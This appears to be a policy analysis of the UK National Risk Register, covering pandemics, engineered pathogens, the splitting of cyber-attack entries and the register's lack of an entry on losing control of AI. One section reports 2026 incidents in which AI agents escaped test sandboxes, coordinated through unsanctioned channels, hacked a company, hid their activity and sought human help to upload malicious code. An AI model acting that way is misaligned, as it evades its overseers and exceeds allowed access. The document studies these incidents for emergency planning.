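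One reason for doing this is that influenza has caused most recent pandemics, and another is that planners need some figure for hospital beds. The Cabinet Office explained in the 2023 edition that experts consider a respiratory disease the most likely cause of the next pandemic, and that the government also prepares for infections spread by touch, blood, sex, food, water and insects. Exercise Pegasus, the national pandemic exercise, tested this wider approach with an invented enterovirus, from a family of viruses that can cause meningitis and paralysis. The government's plans and exercises therefore reflect more of the variety Hallett asked for than the published register does, which still has one pandemic scenario.

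A newer document goes further. UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) is the UK Health Security Agency's first comparison of the health emergencies it has to consider. It came out in June 2026 and covers 22 risks, with separate scenarios for the two most serious:

| | Influenza pandemic | Coronavirus pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| People infected | 33.5 million with symptoms, over two years | 10 million confirmed, in the first year |
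| Severity | 4% need hospital care, and a quarter of those need critical care | 100,000 deaths in the first year |
| Course | Several waves, spreading before measures can stop it | One very large wave, which declines after six months |
| Other assumptions | Economic cost of £1.9 trillion | Vaccination begins after about three months |

The coronavirus scenario includes testing, restrictions and vaccination, as Hallett wanted, but it is hardly a worst case. Britain recorded its 100,000th Covid-19 death less than a year after the first, and the earliest Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year to arrive.

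UKHSA gave disease X no score of its own. It expects an unknown pathogen to behave much like one of its existing scenarios, admits that it cannot guarantee this, and considers its method unsuitable for "an entirely hypothetical threat". The Cabinet Office uses a very similar method but does publish a score. It can do so because it has the record of past influenza pandemics to draw on.

The two bodies may also disagree about likelihood. In *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*, Le Net (2026) reported for GB News that the agency puts the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic above 25%, one band higher than the register does. The agency's summary gives only a single range covering all its respiratory risks, from 1–5% to over 25%. The agency also warns that it has modelled pandemics only for respiratory diseases, which may make those diseases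 look worse than others.

### Engineered organisms

The British system has no separate entry for a deliberately altered pathogen. Officials deal with it in several places, depending on how it might cause harm.

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* lists the expansion of engineering biology, the design and modification of living things for practical purposes, as a chronic risk. The topic has a chapter and appears alongside antibiotic resistance, animal diseases and plant pests.

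A laboratory accident is an acute risk. *Accidental work-related (laboratory) release of a hazardous pathogen*, from an earlier web edition of the Cabinet Office's register, describes an influenza-type virus that escapes and spreads through close contact. Staff identify it quickly because of the strict rules on such work, effective antivirals are available at once, and the outbreak stays local and ends within weeks. These assumptions may suit a known virus in a well-run laboratory, but they would not suit an organism altered to resist treatment, or one whose escape nobody noticed. As with the emerging disease of 2019, containment is assumed to succeed.

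A deliberate release of a pathogen falls under the register's three entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The UK Government rates the most severe of them catastrophic. Because each entry covers all four kinds of weapon, readers cannot tell how likely the government considers a biological attack, or whether its estimate has changed.

An engineered pathogen that escaped control would presumably fall under the pandemic entry, whatever its origin. This makes sense for hospitals, which would treat the same patients either way. But if the pandemic entry's likelihood score still comes from the historical record, as its value suggests, it reflects how often natural pandemics have occurred. The laboratory entry is based on the assumption that no epidemic follows. Both entries could therefore omit a rising chance of a man-made pandemic.

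The UK government thinks the danger is rising. Its *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report published on the same day as the 2026 register, warns that AI and other new tools give more people the skills and knowledge for high-risk research at low cost. This increases the risk of accidents and gives hostile groups new opportunities to develop biological weapons. The report says the technologies are "evolving more rapidly than traditional policy frameworks can adapt".

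None of this has visibly changed a score. The UK Government's guide to the 2026 register describes seven new entries, from a cyber attack on water companies to disruption of the criminal justice system, and none of them is biological. It says officials monitor how AI affects the listed risks, but its only example is cyber attacks. Analysts may have found too little evidence to raise a biological score. Or they may have raised an estimate without outsiders noticing, because the likelihood of a pandemic could rise from 6% to 24% and stay in the same band.

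For now, the UK government is responding to AI-assisted biology mainly through other policies. Over the next year, it plans to decide whether to put its guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders into law, and to look at options for legislation on AI-enabled biological capabilities.

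## How did cyber attacks grow from one general entry to many specific ones?

The first public British register, in 2008, had one general entry on electronic attack. The register now has at least eleven entries on cyber attacks, while engineered pathogens have no entry of their own. Each cyber entry describes an attack on a different target, such as the gas network, the health service or a bank.

### Top priority, minor impact

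In 2010 the UK government placed cyber attacks among its four highest security priorities, in the top tier of the National Security Risk Assessment that Blagden later criticised. The government's fact sheet describes the risk as "hostile attacks upon UK cyber space" by other states and large-scale cyber crime. The other three risks in the tier were terrorism, an international military crisis, and a major accident or natural hazard such as an influenza pandemic.

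Attackers had already disrupted banks, newspapers and government websites in Estonia in 2007, and in the summer of 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The fact sheet mentions no incidents, so it does not show what persuaded the ministers on the National Security Council.

The public register rated the danger much lower than ministers had. In 2020 it still gave a cyber attack an impact of "minor", according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* (2023). The two judgements are compatible because ministers had ranked all hostile activity and large-scale crime together and considered likelihood as well as impact, whereas the register's impact score applies to a single event. Hundreds of attacks a year can make cyber security a national priority even if each one has only a minor impact.

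### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry began spreading between computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least a third of NHS trusts in England. Staff cancelled thousands of appointments, and some emergency departments sent patients elsewhere. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many NHS organisations had not installed it.

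The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017) came out in September 2017, only four months after the WannaCry attack. A separate public entry for an attack on health and social care did not appear until July 2023, according to the Cabinet Office's *Cyber* (2023), a page of the online register. WannaCry is the obvious precedent for that entry, but the order of events does not prove that it caused the listing.

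### The split of 2023

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) has entries for cyber attacks on eight targets. The entries for gas, electricity, civil nuclear sites and fuel supplies are in the chapter on terrorism. Those for health and social care, transport and telecommunications are in a chapter on cyber attacks, and the one for a retail bank is under state threats. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government* (2023) also counts the entries for attacks on government and on financial infrastructure, for a total of ten.

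Officials may have divided the risk in the classified assessment years before the 2023 edition of the public register. That edition was the first to follow the classified structure, so some of its "new" entries may have been new only to the public. The government was already organising the protection of infrastructure by sector. The UK government's *Public Summary of Sector Security and Resilience Plans 2018* (2019) describes the dangers to each critical sector and who is responsible for managing them. The public waited six years after WannaCry for the health entry, but officials may have started planning much sooner.

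The fuel entry also has a likely precedent. In May 2021 ransomware shut down the Colonial Pipeline, the largest fuel pipeline in the United States, for several days and caused shortages along the East Coast. The UK government's *2022 cyber security incentives and regulation review* (2022) describes the attack, so British officials had taken note of it by the year before the fuel entry appeared, though this does not show that they wrote the entry because of it.

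The scores also changed in 2023. ITPro reported that the impact of a cyber attack on infrastructure had risen from "minor" to "moderate", or 3 out of 5, which put it above a small chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack such as the Salisbury poisoning. The likelihood of the cyber attack was 5–25% over two years. On the example bands in the 2025 edition, a rise from minor to moderate means a rise from millions of pounds of damage to hundreds of millions.

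Some of this increase may be due to a change in method. In the same edition, after Covid-19, the UK government began measuring harm to its own ability to deliver services and revised several other measures. Ransomware that stops public services would score higher under this method even if attackers had become no more capable.

The register's text also describes separate cyber attack scenarios for different sectors, but its chart does not give them separate scores. The entries for health, transport and telecommunications all have the same risk number, 11, and The Record noted that officials gave one combined rating of "moderate" to cyber attacks on all the infrastructure sectors. A reader can learn how an attack on a nuclear site would differ from one on the railways, but not which the government considers worse.

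The combined rating is especially awkward for electricity, because a total failure of the national grid has its own entry, with an impact of "catastrophic", and an attack that caused such a failure would do the same damage. The UK and the EU blamed Russia's security service for a smaller attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which failed but could have left 500,000 people without power, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*.

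### The additions of July 2026

The 2026 edition added cyber attacks on three more targets. Infosecurity Magazine summarised the scenarios:

| Target | What happens | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Data infrastructure | A sophisticated attack on one or more data centres that house many companies' computers. The attackers can take customer data, intellectual property and operational details. | Days to weeks for disaster recovery, but possibly years to restore the information |
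| Water | Destructive malware enters a water company's control systems and disrupts water and wastewater services for a large population. | Several months |
| Police | Forces lose access to intelligence and other essential information. Investigations and prosecutions are compromised, and officers are less safe. | The worst effects last days, the disruption possibly months |

All three have a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact, the same bands as the sector attacks in 2023. The UK Government's guide still uses number 11 for cyber attacks in general, so the three identical scores may be another group average.

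The Cabinet Office's press release for the new edition, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), linked all three additions to the rapid spread of more sophisticated artificial intelligence. For the water entry, the UK Government's guide also cites lessons from "reported cyber attacks targeting the water sector", without naming them. This is the clearest documented link between real incidents and any of the cyber entries.

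For data centres, the guide points to the country's growing reliance on vulnerable systems. The UK government's *Protecting and enhancing the security and resilience of UK data infrastructure* had already warned that the amount and value of the data in data centres made them an attractive target for hostile states and criminals.

The police entry is unusual because the plan to add it was made public before the entry itself was published. In its *Supplementary Written evidence* to Parliament, dated 27 April 2026, the National Police Chiefs' Council said that officials were adding the risk to the classified assessment as "R98" and that it was not yet in the public version. The public version included it eleven weeks later. In the council's fuller account of the scenario, malware spreads across national and local systems and affects every UK force, or a critical number in one region. Forces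 then have to disconnect from their own core systems to contain it. The council said that malicious tools had become easier to obtain, that AI had improved methods of attack, and that international tension had grown. It did not name a past attack as the reason for the entry.

### Why planners divide the risk by target

A single entry for "cyber attack" would be too vague for a hospital or a water company to plan from, because the emergencies that follow an attack have little in common, even if the malware works in much the same way. A hospital needs paper records and somewhere to send its ambulances, while a water company needs engineers who can run pumps and valves by hand, and tankers if they can't.

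Dividing the risk also gives each part to a department with the power to act on it. Cyber attacks as a whole could not be matched so clearly to one department and one law. For example, the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* describes an attack on a major telecommunications provider that affects millions of customers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology leads on this risk, and introduced the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, which underpins the security requirements for networks. Providers must assess the risks and take appropriate measures.

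It also partly answers Blagden's "apples and elephants" complaint, because malware taking control of the water supply is an event that planners can compare with others.

### One cause, several sectors

WannaCry also shows the weakness of organising a register by target. It spread to any vulnerable Windows computer it could reach and was not aimed at the NHS. On the same weekend, it disrupted the Spanish telecommunications company Telefónica and stopped production at Renault factories in France. A British register organised this way would have listed it as an attack on health care, although the cause was a flaw in software that every sector used.

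Scores for separate sectors cannot show whether the sectors are likely to fail together. Suppose that each of eight sectors has a 10% chance of a severe attack within two years. The attacks might have unrelated causes, or they might all depend on one weakness that the eight sectors share:

| Chance within two years | Unrelated causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| A particular sector suffers an attack | 10% | 10% |
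| At least one sector does | 57% | 10% |
| At least four sectors do | 0.5% | 10% |

In the table, every sector scores 4 for likelihood whether attacks have unrelated causes or a single shared one. But an attack on at least half the sectors would score 2 if the causes were unrelated and 4 if they were shared, in which case all eight sectors would need help at once. Real attacks fall between these two cases. The 2023 score is also easy to misread. Infosecurity Magazine reported it as a 5–25% chance of a serious attack on critical infrastructure, but if the sectors' risks are even partly independent, the chance that at least one sector suffers such an attack is higher than the typical chance for each.

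There is good evidence that sectors share weaknesses. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began through applications exposed to the internet, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or remote services. Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that flaws "tolerated for far too long" can now be found and exploited on an unprecedented scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Attackers who can search for such flaws cheaply and automatically have less need to choose one sector.

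Attackers also commonly get in through suppliers. The Cabinet Office reported in July 2026 that serious attacks on business supply chains were rising sharply, and the National Police Chiefs' Council named outside suppliers as a way into police data. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) warned of a "cascading cyber crisis" in which coordinated or interconnected attacks spread rapidly.

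An attack on several sectors could also remove the help that each sector's plan relies on. The police are a fallback for social care, health and fire services, as their council told Parliament. A hospital's plan may therefore assume a working police force, and the police plan may assume a working telephone network, which is sensible if only one target is attacked.

Some entries do cover infrastructure and companies that many sectors depend on, such as large data centres and telecommunications providers. The 2026 edition also has an entry for "digital resilience failure", based on the global IT outage of July 2024, but that entry concerns an accident. Among the entries for deliberate attacks, the one on data centres comes closest to describing a supplier whose failure would hurt several sectors at once.

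### Comparing the entries with real incidents

The NCSC counts the attacks it hears about in years that end on 31 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) and Constantin give the figures for the two most recent years:

| Year to August | Reports | Incidents needing NCSC support | "Nationally significant" incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

The 204 nationally significant incidents were a record, up from 89 the year before. The number then fell by 61%, even though reports rose by 6%. Constantin gives no reason for the fall. Serious attacks may have become less common, or the agency may have classified them differently, so the fall is weak evidence that Britain has become safer. The latest count also excludes incidents since the end of August.

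A likelihood of 5–25% can be consistent with 284 nationally significant incidents in two years, because the agency's category includes events far milder than a reasonable worst case. According to CIR Magazine's *UK hit by four 'highly significant' cyber attacks a week*, the agency classed only 18 incidents as "highly significant" even in the record year, meaning that they had the potential to seriously disrupt essential services. That was still an increase of nearly 50%, and the third annual rise in a row. A growing number of near misses would be a good reason to review a likelihood score, though the estimate could rise a long way within the 5–25% range and still score 4.

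In RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026), Horne said more than 200 incidents had affected critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026. The agency believed that states were behind about three-quarters of them. But the 2023 register had listed cyber attacks on gas, electricity, nuclear sites and fuel under terrorism, though the government acknowledged that several risks could belong to more than one theme.

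Costs are harder to fit into the register. Constantin reports that the NCSC cites government research putting the cost of malicious cyber activity to UK organisations at £14.7 billion a year. A single event that expensive would be in the catastrophic band for economic damage, but thousands of smaller attacks with the same total cost have no score. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover reported direct costs of about £196 million from an attack in 2025, which is within the band for a "moderate" impact, and the NCSC said the attack had contributed to weak national growth that quarter. However, none of the eleven targets is a manufacturer.

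## Where does AI stand in the UK register?

AI has no scored entry in the register. The government lists it as a chronic risk and asks the owners of other risks to consider how it affects them. Officials chose this approach before the summer of 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped from tests and got into real computer systems. The register also has at least eleven entries on cyber attacks, and the government linked the three newest to the spread of AI.

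### From a mention to a chapter

AI first appeared in the register in August 2023, as Tech Monitor reported. In the UK government's *Foreword* to that edition, Oliver Dowden wrote that technologies such as AI were bringing "a number of risks" along with opportunities. The edition named AI as a chronic risk but described its implications as "spanning chronic and acute". Its examples were an increase in harmful misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness, both of which would develop over years. It gave no example of a sudden emergency that AI might cause.

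The January 2025 edition again named AI as a chronic risk. That July, the UK Government gave it a four-page chapter in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The chapter concentrates on "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and covers biased outputs, privacy, copyright, disinformation, fraud, images of child sexual abuse, lost jobs, falling tax receipts, energy use and an arms race between countries. A diagram connects AI to two acute risks, since someone might use it to design a biological weapon or carry out more sophisticated cyber attacks.

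The chapter does not cover loss of control or AI agents. The closest it comes to either is a phrase in the definition about AI "outpacing safety measures". Almost every danger in the chapter begins with a person or company choosing to use AI in a particular way. Some of the evidence was also old. The only figure for the pace of change, that the computing power used to train models doubles every three to four months, comes from a 2023 review.

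The government called the analysis a snapshot and plans a new one before this Parliament ends. That could be as late as the summer of 2029, so the omission could last four years.

### The 2026 edition

In July 2026 officials added entries on subjects from data centres to the criminal justice system, but none is about AI itself. The closest is "digital resilience failure", whose effects, according to Infosecurity Magazine, include the shutdown of communications, emergency services, transport, border control and financial systems. The entry would be useful if a faulty AI system caused such an outage. But because it deals with technology that stops working, it doesn't cover an out-of-control AI agent that keeps doing something nobody authorised.

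Ministers presented AI mainly as a tool for attackers. Darren Jones, Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, told Parliament that AI "offers new ways for criminals to carry out cyber-attacks against us". Defence Online (2026) described AI as making attacks more sophisticated and more widespread. The UK Government writes in its guide to the new edition that it "continues to monitor" how AI affects the listed risks, and gives the example of cyber attacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch.

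### How AI can change another risk's score

As a formal part of monitoring, risk owners must show at every update how chronic risks contribute to acute ones. The guide lists AI among the chronic risks they must consider.

For the cyber attack on a water company, the owner would ask whether AI lets less skilled groups attempt such an attack, whether it helps them find flaws faster, and how far the company can offset this by using AI to find and fix the flaws first. The answers would change the capability and vulnerability ratings, then the percentage, and possibly the score.

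This approach makes sense for a technology that affects nearly everything, because a single entry for "AI-enabled attacks" would be as vague as the 2008 entry on electronic attack.

However, small increases across many entries can fail to show up in the scores. Suppose AI doubles the chance of each of ten unrelated attacks, from 6% to 12%. Each attack still scores 4, which covers 5% to 25%, so the chart does not change. Yet the chance of at least one attack rises from 46% to 72%. Each owner sees only one of the ten increases, and the published rule does not require anyone to combine them.

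The rule also relies on the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, because owners must consider chronic risks "as set out" there. An owner who follows its AI chapter will consider criminals with better tools, but nothing in the chapter would prompt them to consider an attack that no human ordered.

### The departmental AI register

On 20 February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next edition of the register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), did not say whether it would. He said that officials keep the register's risks under review, that the 2025 edition referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had its own AI risk register. That register covered "the full spectrum of AI risks that could impact the UK", including loss-of-control scenarios.

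Officials had already written such scenarios five months before the national register was published without one. Jarvis did not describe them or give their scores, and DSIT does not appear to have published its register, so outsiders cannot tell whether the scenarios are detailed enough to plan from or whether anyone has rehearsed them. The Covid-19 inquiry never managed to obtain the national plan for SARS, which is a reason for caution about documents that outsiders cannot see.

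A specialist risk assessment for AI could be published, as UKHSA's comparison of health emergencies was. It might need to leave out some technical details, as the national register does for terrorism.

A second question from the same day in February was about the mechanisms for coordinating preparations across government. Kanishka Narayan, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replied for DSIT that many experts took loss of control seriously. He said the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, was studying whether AI could evade human control and how likely models were to act against their instructions. He also mentioned the Alignment Project, which distributes up to £27 million for research into keeping AI systems aligned with human goals. He named no coordinating mechanism, and although research may make loss of control less likely, it does not settle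 who would lead the response.

Responsibility for AI has since moved. Narayan was a junior minister at DSIT in March. By September he was Minister for Artificial Intelligence, attended Cabinet, and held posts in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The government did not say in its autumn announcements which department now keeps the AI risk register.

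### The incidents of summer 2026

In the best-known incident, in July, OpenAI's agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board during a test, escaped the limits on them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, gave this account in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter asking Narayan what reporting rules covered such incidents. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, reports that the agents also tried to conceal their activity.

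Three days after the letter, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update*, that Anthropic and AISI, as well as OpenAI, had reported incidents. In each one, people gave an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days, deciding alone how to proceed. One agent exploited a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through a channel their operators had not intended. Some agents tried to get real people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code to the internet.

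Narayan stressed that all the incidents arose in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. He also said that some environments were badly configured, some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, and some models had been told they were in a simulation and continued to act as if this were true after reaching the real internet. He thought existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

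He also said that the organisations affected had all met the cyber security standards of their jurisdictions. Both statements can be true if the important safeguards are those around the agent. A company could then follow the rules and still be broken into because someone else contained a test badly. This is awkward for emergency planners, because a water company or a hospital has no say in how an AI developer runs its tests.

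The incidents were only partly losses of control, and were closer to near misses. The agents acted outside human oversight, but people regained control, and AISI stopped all relevant activity after detecting its own case. The register requires substantial harm at a national level, and nothing Narayan described caused that.

But they do not look chronic either. The attack on Hugging Face had a beginning, an end and intruders to remove.

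### The government's response

Narayan's statement did not mention the risk register. He announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build the government's ability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had published advice on running agents securely in August. AISI was adding real-time monitoring to its own tests and setting stricter limits on internet access.

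The Cabinet Office announced more measures on 12 October in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it to protect essential services from AI risks, explicitly including loss of control. They would also look at how companies could identify and report near misses. The NCSC and AISI were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In a speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In March he had promised legislation only where evidence showed serious gaps.

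In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. They found, for example, that the government had not defined acceptable harms, could not compel developers to report incidents and had no power to halt a deployment. Neither the report's summary nor its list of gaps mentions the National Risk Register.

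None of these announcements includes a plan to add a scored entry on AI. In March the government offered research as its answer to loss of control. By October it was preparing an emergency response, but outside the system it uses for other emergencies.

### What a scored entry would add

A scored entry would give loss of control an owner with a duty to make sure plans exist. At present AISI has the technical knowledge, the NCSC handles cyber incidents, and Narayan answers to Parliament through two departments. Each could reasonably claim to lead in a crisis, which is a good reason to decide beforehand who would.

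Writing the plan would also reveal what the government cannot do. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had already concluded in September 2025 that ministers lacked "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", according to Whittaker in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. In an exercise, someone would have to decide whether to order a data centre to disconnect its customers, and a lawyer would have to say whether the order was lawful.

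Publishing a scenario would let outside specialists test its assumptions. It might assume, for example, that the developer notices the problem within an hour and can switch the agents off. The entry on a laboratory escape is public, so readers can already object to its hopeful assumptions.

But the government has already started some of this work without an entry. It has found money for an incident response capability, although an entry brings no budget, and it could name a lead department without changing the register. An entry would probably help most outside central government. Local Resilience Forums, hospitals and utilities plan from the national list, and they would need to know what to do if their systems came under attack from AI agents that the developer could not stop.

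### Would it be a different emergency?

Officials can reasonably object that AI agents would cause harm through risks already on the register. If agents shut down a water company's control systems, customers would need water from tankers, just as they would after a criminal attack. The register also has an entry that covers agents stealing data from a data centre. If an attack forces a hospital to cancel operations, the effect on patients is the same whether the attacker is a person or an agent.

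Under the Cabinet Office's rule for adding scenarios, the case for adding loss of control is weak if it rests on different effects, but much stronger if it rests on the need for different planning. With a criminal gang, the police can make arrests and the victim may receive a ransom demand, while a hostile state may respond to sanctions. None of this applies to an AI agent. Officials would first contact the company that built or ran it, and they would have to find every running copy.

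That could be difficult because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes, firms in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Some are "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Once copies are in circulation, the developer cannot switch them all off.

The Cabinet Office has itself argued that planning for a major incident involving AI agents would differ. It said in October that such an incident could develop faster and more widely than the ones governments are designed to handle, and that responding would require new expertise and capabilities. This nearly meets the condition for adding a scenario. Officials have also separated scenarios that differ less, such as a cyber attack on the water supply and an accidental failure.

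### No agreed scenario

A harder problem is deciding what the entry would describe. "Loss of control" can mean anything from an agent that ignores its operator for an afternoon to AI systems that people can never control again. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, treat it as a matter of degree and offer policymakers tools to prepare for it. They point out that a Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already address loss of control. Legislators have therefore used the term without an agreed scenario, but a risk owner needs more detail because they have to estimate how many people would be without power, and for how long.

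Specialists are still working on methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. According to ASIS International's February 2026 summary, *The International AI Safety Report* described loss of control as a hypothesised risk in which at least one system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control may be expensive or even impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July, includes a section on loss-of-control risk assessment among its research priorities.

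Still, the register does not need a scenario that covers every meaning of "loss of control". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) separates sudden from gradual loss of control and traces the steps from hazard to harm. The distinction fits the British system. A sudden loss is an acute risk, while a gradual loss, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back, is a chronic risk and belongs in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

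The summer's incidents suggest a modest version of the sudden kind, in which hundreds of agents escape from a test at a foreign company, spread through a flaw that nobody has yet fixed, and disrupt hospitals and telecommunications providers for two weeks while engineers look for the remaining copies. Something similar to each element had happened by September 2026, except for the disruption and the difficulty of stopping the agents. This scenario would be severe enough to plan for, and officials could do so without taking a position on human extinction.

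An entry on permanent loss of control over AI would be much less useful. Officials once left out a large meteor strike because they could do little to plan for it. They could also do little to plan for a loss of control from which nobody could recover, and preventing one is a task for AI policy.

### Estimating the likelihood

Several people have estimated the likelihood of losing control of AI, although there is no long record from which to calculate a rate. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, an Australian analysis, put it at 10–20% within five years, using the UK's assessment as a benchmark. That scores 4 for likelihood on the UK scale, the same as a pandemic. But part of the justification for the figure is that nobody knows what will happen if companies succeed in building artificial general intelligence. The figure expresses serious concern,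 and other careful people could arrive at 1% or 50%.

A larger exercise produced similar numbers for AI in general. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts considered the chance of catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. They put it at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, assuming that current trends continue. In several areas, including dangerous capabilities and cyber attacks, they put it above 10% even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions.

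If the 18 dangers were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they all happened together or not at all, it would be 10%. The experts presumably believed that the dangers overlap, but an official can't tell how much from the individual estimates. A million deaths and a loss of $100 billion are also very different events for an emergency planner. The survey is good evidence that specialists are worried, but it gives an official little basis for choosing between one likelihood score and the next.

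The register can include risks this uncertain. In 2026, officials listed a new digital outage risk whose likelihood, according to Infosecurity Magazine, ranges from 1% to above 25%, and whose impact ranges from moderate to catastrophic. That likelihood range covers three of the register's five scores. It would be inconsistent for officials to exclude loss of control only because its range is wide.

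Data are also lacking partly because of policy. As the Commons committee noted, developers have no legal duty to report incidents, so nobody outside the companies knows how often agents exceed their instructions. A near-miss reporting scheme would start a record like the NCSC's annual count of cyber attacks, though changes in the first few years' figures would reflect both how often incidents happened and how willing companies were to report them.

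### Why the scales fit badly

Once officials had a scenario, they would have to choose between the two routes for assessing likelihood. The malicious route requires them to rate the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. In the summer's incidents, the people who set the tasks did not intend the harm, and it is hard to say that a model intends a real attack if it believes it is in a simulation.

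Analysts could replace intent with propensity, meaning how often a model does something its operator has not authorised. AISI already studies propensity alongside capability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses related headings for AI as a source of threat: capability, intent and control. Under such a scheme, the control rating would describe how well the developer can contain its agents.

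This would suit the hazard better, but turning test results into a national probability would still be difficult, because the probability depends on how many agents are running and what they can access. A fault that occurs once in a million tasks will rarely appear in laboratory tests, but it will occur about once a day at a company that runs a million tasks a day.

Assessing AI as a non-malicious risk doesn't require a judgement about intent, but the assessment covers five years, and AI changes quickly. In July 2025 the government's main public analysis of AI risk did not mention agents. A year later, hundreds of agents were coordinating to evade their operators' limits. Risk owners who had based a five-year estimate on the systems of 2025 would have had to revise it within about a year.

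A two-year window would be easier to forecast, but it would hide much of a growing risk. The Strategist's estimate of 10–20% over five years shows how much the choice matters:

| Yearly risk | Over five years | Score | In the first two years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 10–20% | 4 | 4–9% | 3 or 4 |
| Doubles every year | 10–20% | 4 | 1–2% | 3 |

If the risk doubles every year, about nine-tenths of it falls in the last three years, outside the two-year window. An owner could therefore accept the Strategist's estimate and still report a 1–2% chance. The lower score would be correct under the rules, but someone comparing it with a flood risk would be misled.

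Impact is easier to score for the modest scenario. The risk's owner can score two weeks of disruption to hospitals and telecommunications on the same seven areas of harm as any other emergency, and could use figures from the existing cyber entries. The more extreme versions would all score 5.

### An entry without a score

The register could cover loss of control of AI without giving it a full scored entry. It already describes an attack on a NATO ally and a conventional attack on the UK without plotting either on its chart. Officials could use the same format to publish a scenario for loss of control and name a lead department while methods for estimating its likelihood develop.

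Officials could also divide the risk by size, as they do for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. An escape that disrupts one company would need a different level of response from one that disrupts several essential services, and the smaller one would be easier to score because it resembles incidents that have already happened.

An unscored entry may get less attention than a high-scoring one, because planners use the chart to decide what to work on first and the entry would be missing from it. It also wouldn't show whether the danger was growing. Still, it would answer the practical objections better than the present arrangement does. Officials had loss-of-control scenarios as of February and are building a team to respond to one, but local planners cannot learn from the 2026 register what that team is preparing for.

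## How do US intelligence assessments take up new technologies?

The Annual Threat Assessment is a public report in which the US intelligence agencies tell Congress what they think threatens the country. It describes foreign governments, terrorists, criminals and new technologies in prose, without scoring them. The agencies can therefore add or drop a subject quickly. They listed genome editing alongside nuclear missiles less than four years after scientists published the CRISPR technique, and AI had its own heading by 2016, seven years before it appeared in the British register.

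### How the agencies write the report

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the 18 agencies and offices of the US intelligence community, including the CIA and the National Security Agency. Its National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts, prepares the report with all of them and other parts of government, according to ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). Gabbard (2025), then the director, told senators in *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* that the analysts also use published material and information from companies.

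Directors gave Congress such a statement almost every year before any law required it. James Clapper, director from 2010 to 2017, delivered his in March 2011, February 2012 and March 2013. The agencies published none in 2020. Congress then required the report in the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2021. The two latest editions came out on 25 March 2025 and 18 March 2026.

Analysts can add material until a few days before publication. The 2026 edition uses information up to 14 March, and its cyber section mentions an attack on an American medical technology company on 11 March, a week before the report came out. A hazard that emerges in April can't be included until the next edition, almost a year later, but the agencies can issue separate warnings in the meantime. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cyber security agency accused China of large-scale "distillation",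 which means training one model on the outputs of another developer's model (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

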